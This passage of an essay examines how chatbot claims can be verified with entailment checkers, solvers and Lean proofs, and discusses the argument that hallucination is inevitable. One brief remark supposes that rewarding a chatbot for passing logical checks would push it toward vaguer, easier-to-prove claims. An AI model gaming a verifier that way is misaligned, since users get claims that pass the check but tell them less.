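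The alternative is to leave the sources in ordinary language. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) split a chatbot's answer into single claims. A small language model then compares each claim with passages of different lengths from the source. One clearly contradicted claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

A checker of this kind can handle the court claim without a solver. If it finds a judgment dated 12 March 1998, it can report that the source supports the year. For the dose, it can find the sentence that gives 15 mg per kilogram, but a language model then has to apply the rule to a child of 20 kg. It would be safer for the model to find the sentence and show it to the user, and for a solver to do the multiplication and comparison.

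The VeriFin results support using a solver for calculations, but they do not show that formal logic would improve the checking of names, dates or quotations. Once the system has found the right source for these, there is little left to derive.

Both methods fail if the search misses contrary evidence. A checker may find the leaflet's 15 mg rule but overlook a later revision that lowers it to 10 mg. Kekatos and colleagues propose that systems guarantee only that they considered every relevant document in a named collection up to a given date. A user would then know, for instance, that the answer took into account every relevant leaflet in the regulator's database on 1 October.

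### True statements that mislead

Even when every premise is true and the logic is valid, a reader may form a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." In logic, "and" means only that both things happened. Most readers will infer that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is true but misleading.

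Conditional statements cause similar trouble. Using the invented leaflet, Lean can prove that "If the child weighs less than 20 kg, 400 mg exceeds the limit." But a parent may take this to mean that 400 mg is allowed for a child of 22 kg, whose limit is 330 mg. The dose is within the limit only for children who weigh at least about 26.7 kg.

Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list what readers are likely to infer from a claim, then checking those inferences too. In the dose example, the system would also check "400 mg is within the limit for a child of 22 kg" and find it false. They have not tested this proposal, and they acknowledge the model may invent inferences no reader would draw.

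Several of the other examples are artificial, such as a claim that tariffs will rise "for either France or some other European countries" when the source mentions only France. A chatbot is unlikely to write such a sentence unless its training rewards it for passing a logical check. That reward would encourage vaguer claims, because they are often easier to prove.

### Physics and chemistry

The empirical sciences fall between mathematics and record-keeping. A proof checker can verify each step of their calculations, even long ones, but their laws and measurements come from experiments.

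In a 2024 New York Times article that The Star republished, David Silver of Google DeepMind gave the speed of sound, 343 metres per second, as an example of a verifiable truth about the physical world. A textbook formula gives the square of that speed in terms of the temperature and some properties of air. With standard values, a formal version could read:

```
theorem sound (v T : ℝ) (positive : v > 0)
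    (temperature : T = 293.15)
    (law : v ^ 2 = 1.4 * 8.314 * T / 0.02896) :
    343 < v ∧ v < 344
```

The temperature is 293.15 kelvin, or 20 °C, and the symbol ∧ means "and". The other numbers are the ratio of air's two heat capacities, the gas constant and the mass in kilograms of one mole of air. The conclusion follows by arithmetic. The formula assumes that air behaves like an ideal gas. This is a good approximation in a room but not at very high pressure, and experiments have to establish where the formula holds.

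Writing out the premises also shows that the figure depends on temperature. The same formula gives about 331 metres per second at 0 °C, so a chatbot that quotes 343 without a temperature has left out part of the claim.

But if the chatbot entered 20°C as 20 without converting it to kelvin, Lean could prove that sound travels at about 90 metres per second. A formal library could prevent this by giving kelvin and degrees Celsius different types, just as Lean distinguishes natural numbers from integers. Types would not reveal that a thermometer reads five degrees too high, however.

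In chemistry, a program can prove that an equation balances. Hydrogen peroxide could break down into water and oxygen, or into hydrogen and oxygen:

2 H₂O₂ → 2 H₂O + O₂

H₂O₂ → H₂ + O₂

Both equations have the same number of each kind of atom on both sides. In a bottle of hydrogen peroxide, only the reaction that produces water takes place. Counting atoms rules out impossible reactions, but chemists need experiments, or theories tested by experiment, to learn which of the possible ones happen.

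The same division applies to more advanced theories. The Lean formalization of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, published in 2025, proves a theorem about how well an observer can tell certain quantum states apart. Anyone who applies the theorem to a laboratory device must still show that the device produces those states.

### What Harmonic and others predict

When Harmonic demonstrated Aristotle in 2024, many leading researchers expected its techniques to extend to computer programming and other areas, according to the same New York Times article. The prediction has held up well for programming. Agents have since proved every theorem in a benchmark about computer programs, and Harmonic's users have applied Aristotle to cryptographic software. The method suits programs because a developer can specify what the code should do, and a proof can cover every input the specification allows.

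The article also says that a system that writes reliable code could act as an agent on the internet, and that many researchers thought such agents could eventually automate almost any digital work. But an agent needs more than reliable code. A proof that a program books the flight described in its specification does not show that the airline's website lists the right departure time, or that the user wanted that flight.

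Silver expects AI systems to verify physical truths using information from the world. He told The New York Times that "truth can come from the world" and that a system that gets feedback from it can keep improving. He may well be right, but the feedback would come from measurements, not proofs. Such a system would use reinforcement learning, as AlphaProof does, but with an instrument in place of Lean. An instrument can be faulty, and a measurement covers only the conditions of the experiment, whereas a proof covers every case in its statement.

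Angela Fan, a research scientist at Meta, was more cautious. She told the newspaper that things are very different "once you step out of the mathematical realm", because a system then often has no absolute right and wrong to learn from. Her objection applies best to questions of judgement, such as whether a film is good. It applies less well to factual questions, such as the year of a court decision, where there is a right answer and the difficulty is getting access to it.

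Harmonic has built a product around Lean that can decline some questions outside its range, but this is not evidence that proof can establish empirical facts. Training on proofs might make a model more truthful in general, though there is little evidence for this.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no training method can eliminate hallucination. The paper considers a simplified world in which every question has one correct answer, given by a function that a program can compute. A model counts as hallucinating if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training.

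Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, each at every stage of its training, and write down their answers to a numbered list of questions. The start of such a table could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
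| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer (f) | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, shown in bold, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. Continuing this way makes every model on the list wrong on at least one question. The function f is computable because a program can find the correct answer to question 50, for example, by running the 50th model on it and choosing a different answer.

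A model that made only one mistake would be nearly perfect, so the paper proves a stronger result. When questions can have many possible answers, f can answer each question n differently from all of the first n models. The 50th model is then wrong on question 50 and every question after it. The argument applies to any list of models that a program can generate, including the training stages of a single model. More data or a larger network does not help, because the argument depends only on a program being able to compute the model's answers.

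Xu and colleagues start with the models and then construct a function f that disagrees with them. They do not show that a model must get some of the real capital cities wrong. Because their formal world is part of the real one, they conclude that hallucination is inevitable in reality too. But their proof establishes only that any given model will answer some computable questions incorrectly, and those may be questions that nobody asks.

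Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a similar objection in an interview with the journalist Lauren Leffer for Scientific American. He said the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to explain why particular fabrications happen. He added that the problem is wider than the theorem suggests, because models also hallucinate on simple requests. The paper itself states that it does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. Inventing the title of someone's dissertation is such an error, because giving the real title requires no difficult computation.

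Infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues in response to the theorem. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than an encyclopedia, and a model could get all of them wrong without any user noticing.

The theorem does not rule out proof checking either. Xu and colleagues state that their result for individual models does not apply when a system receives information about the correct answers from outside its training examples, for instance from a database or a symbolic reasoner. They consider such aids promising but leave open how far they will scale. A chatbot connected to Lean is still a computable function, so the diagonal argument can still construct an f that differs from its answers. But if the chatbot has correctly proved that 17 is prime, an f that differs on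 that question gives the false answer that 17 is composite.

Kambhampati regards language models as good generators of ideas and recommends combining them with verifiers, which can be people or other programs.

Allowing a model to refuse questions also changes the result. The paper's formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever it differs from f's answer, but its discussion allows a model to refuse any number of questions. The diagonal argument then applies only once the model answers a question outside its training data, and a model that refuses every question does not hallucinate. The program that Kalai and colleagues describe, which answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know", falls within this exception as long as its database is correct.

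Unlike that program, a chatbot connected to Lean can answer mathematical questions that are in no database, while still refusing when it finds no proof. It has no such advantage with the court case, where it has to find a record of the decision or say that it does not know the year.
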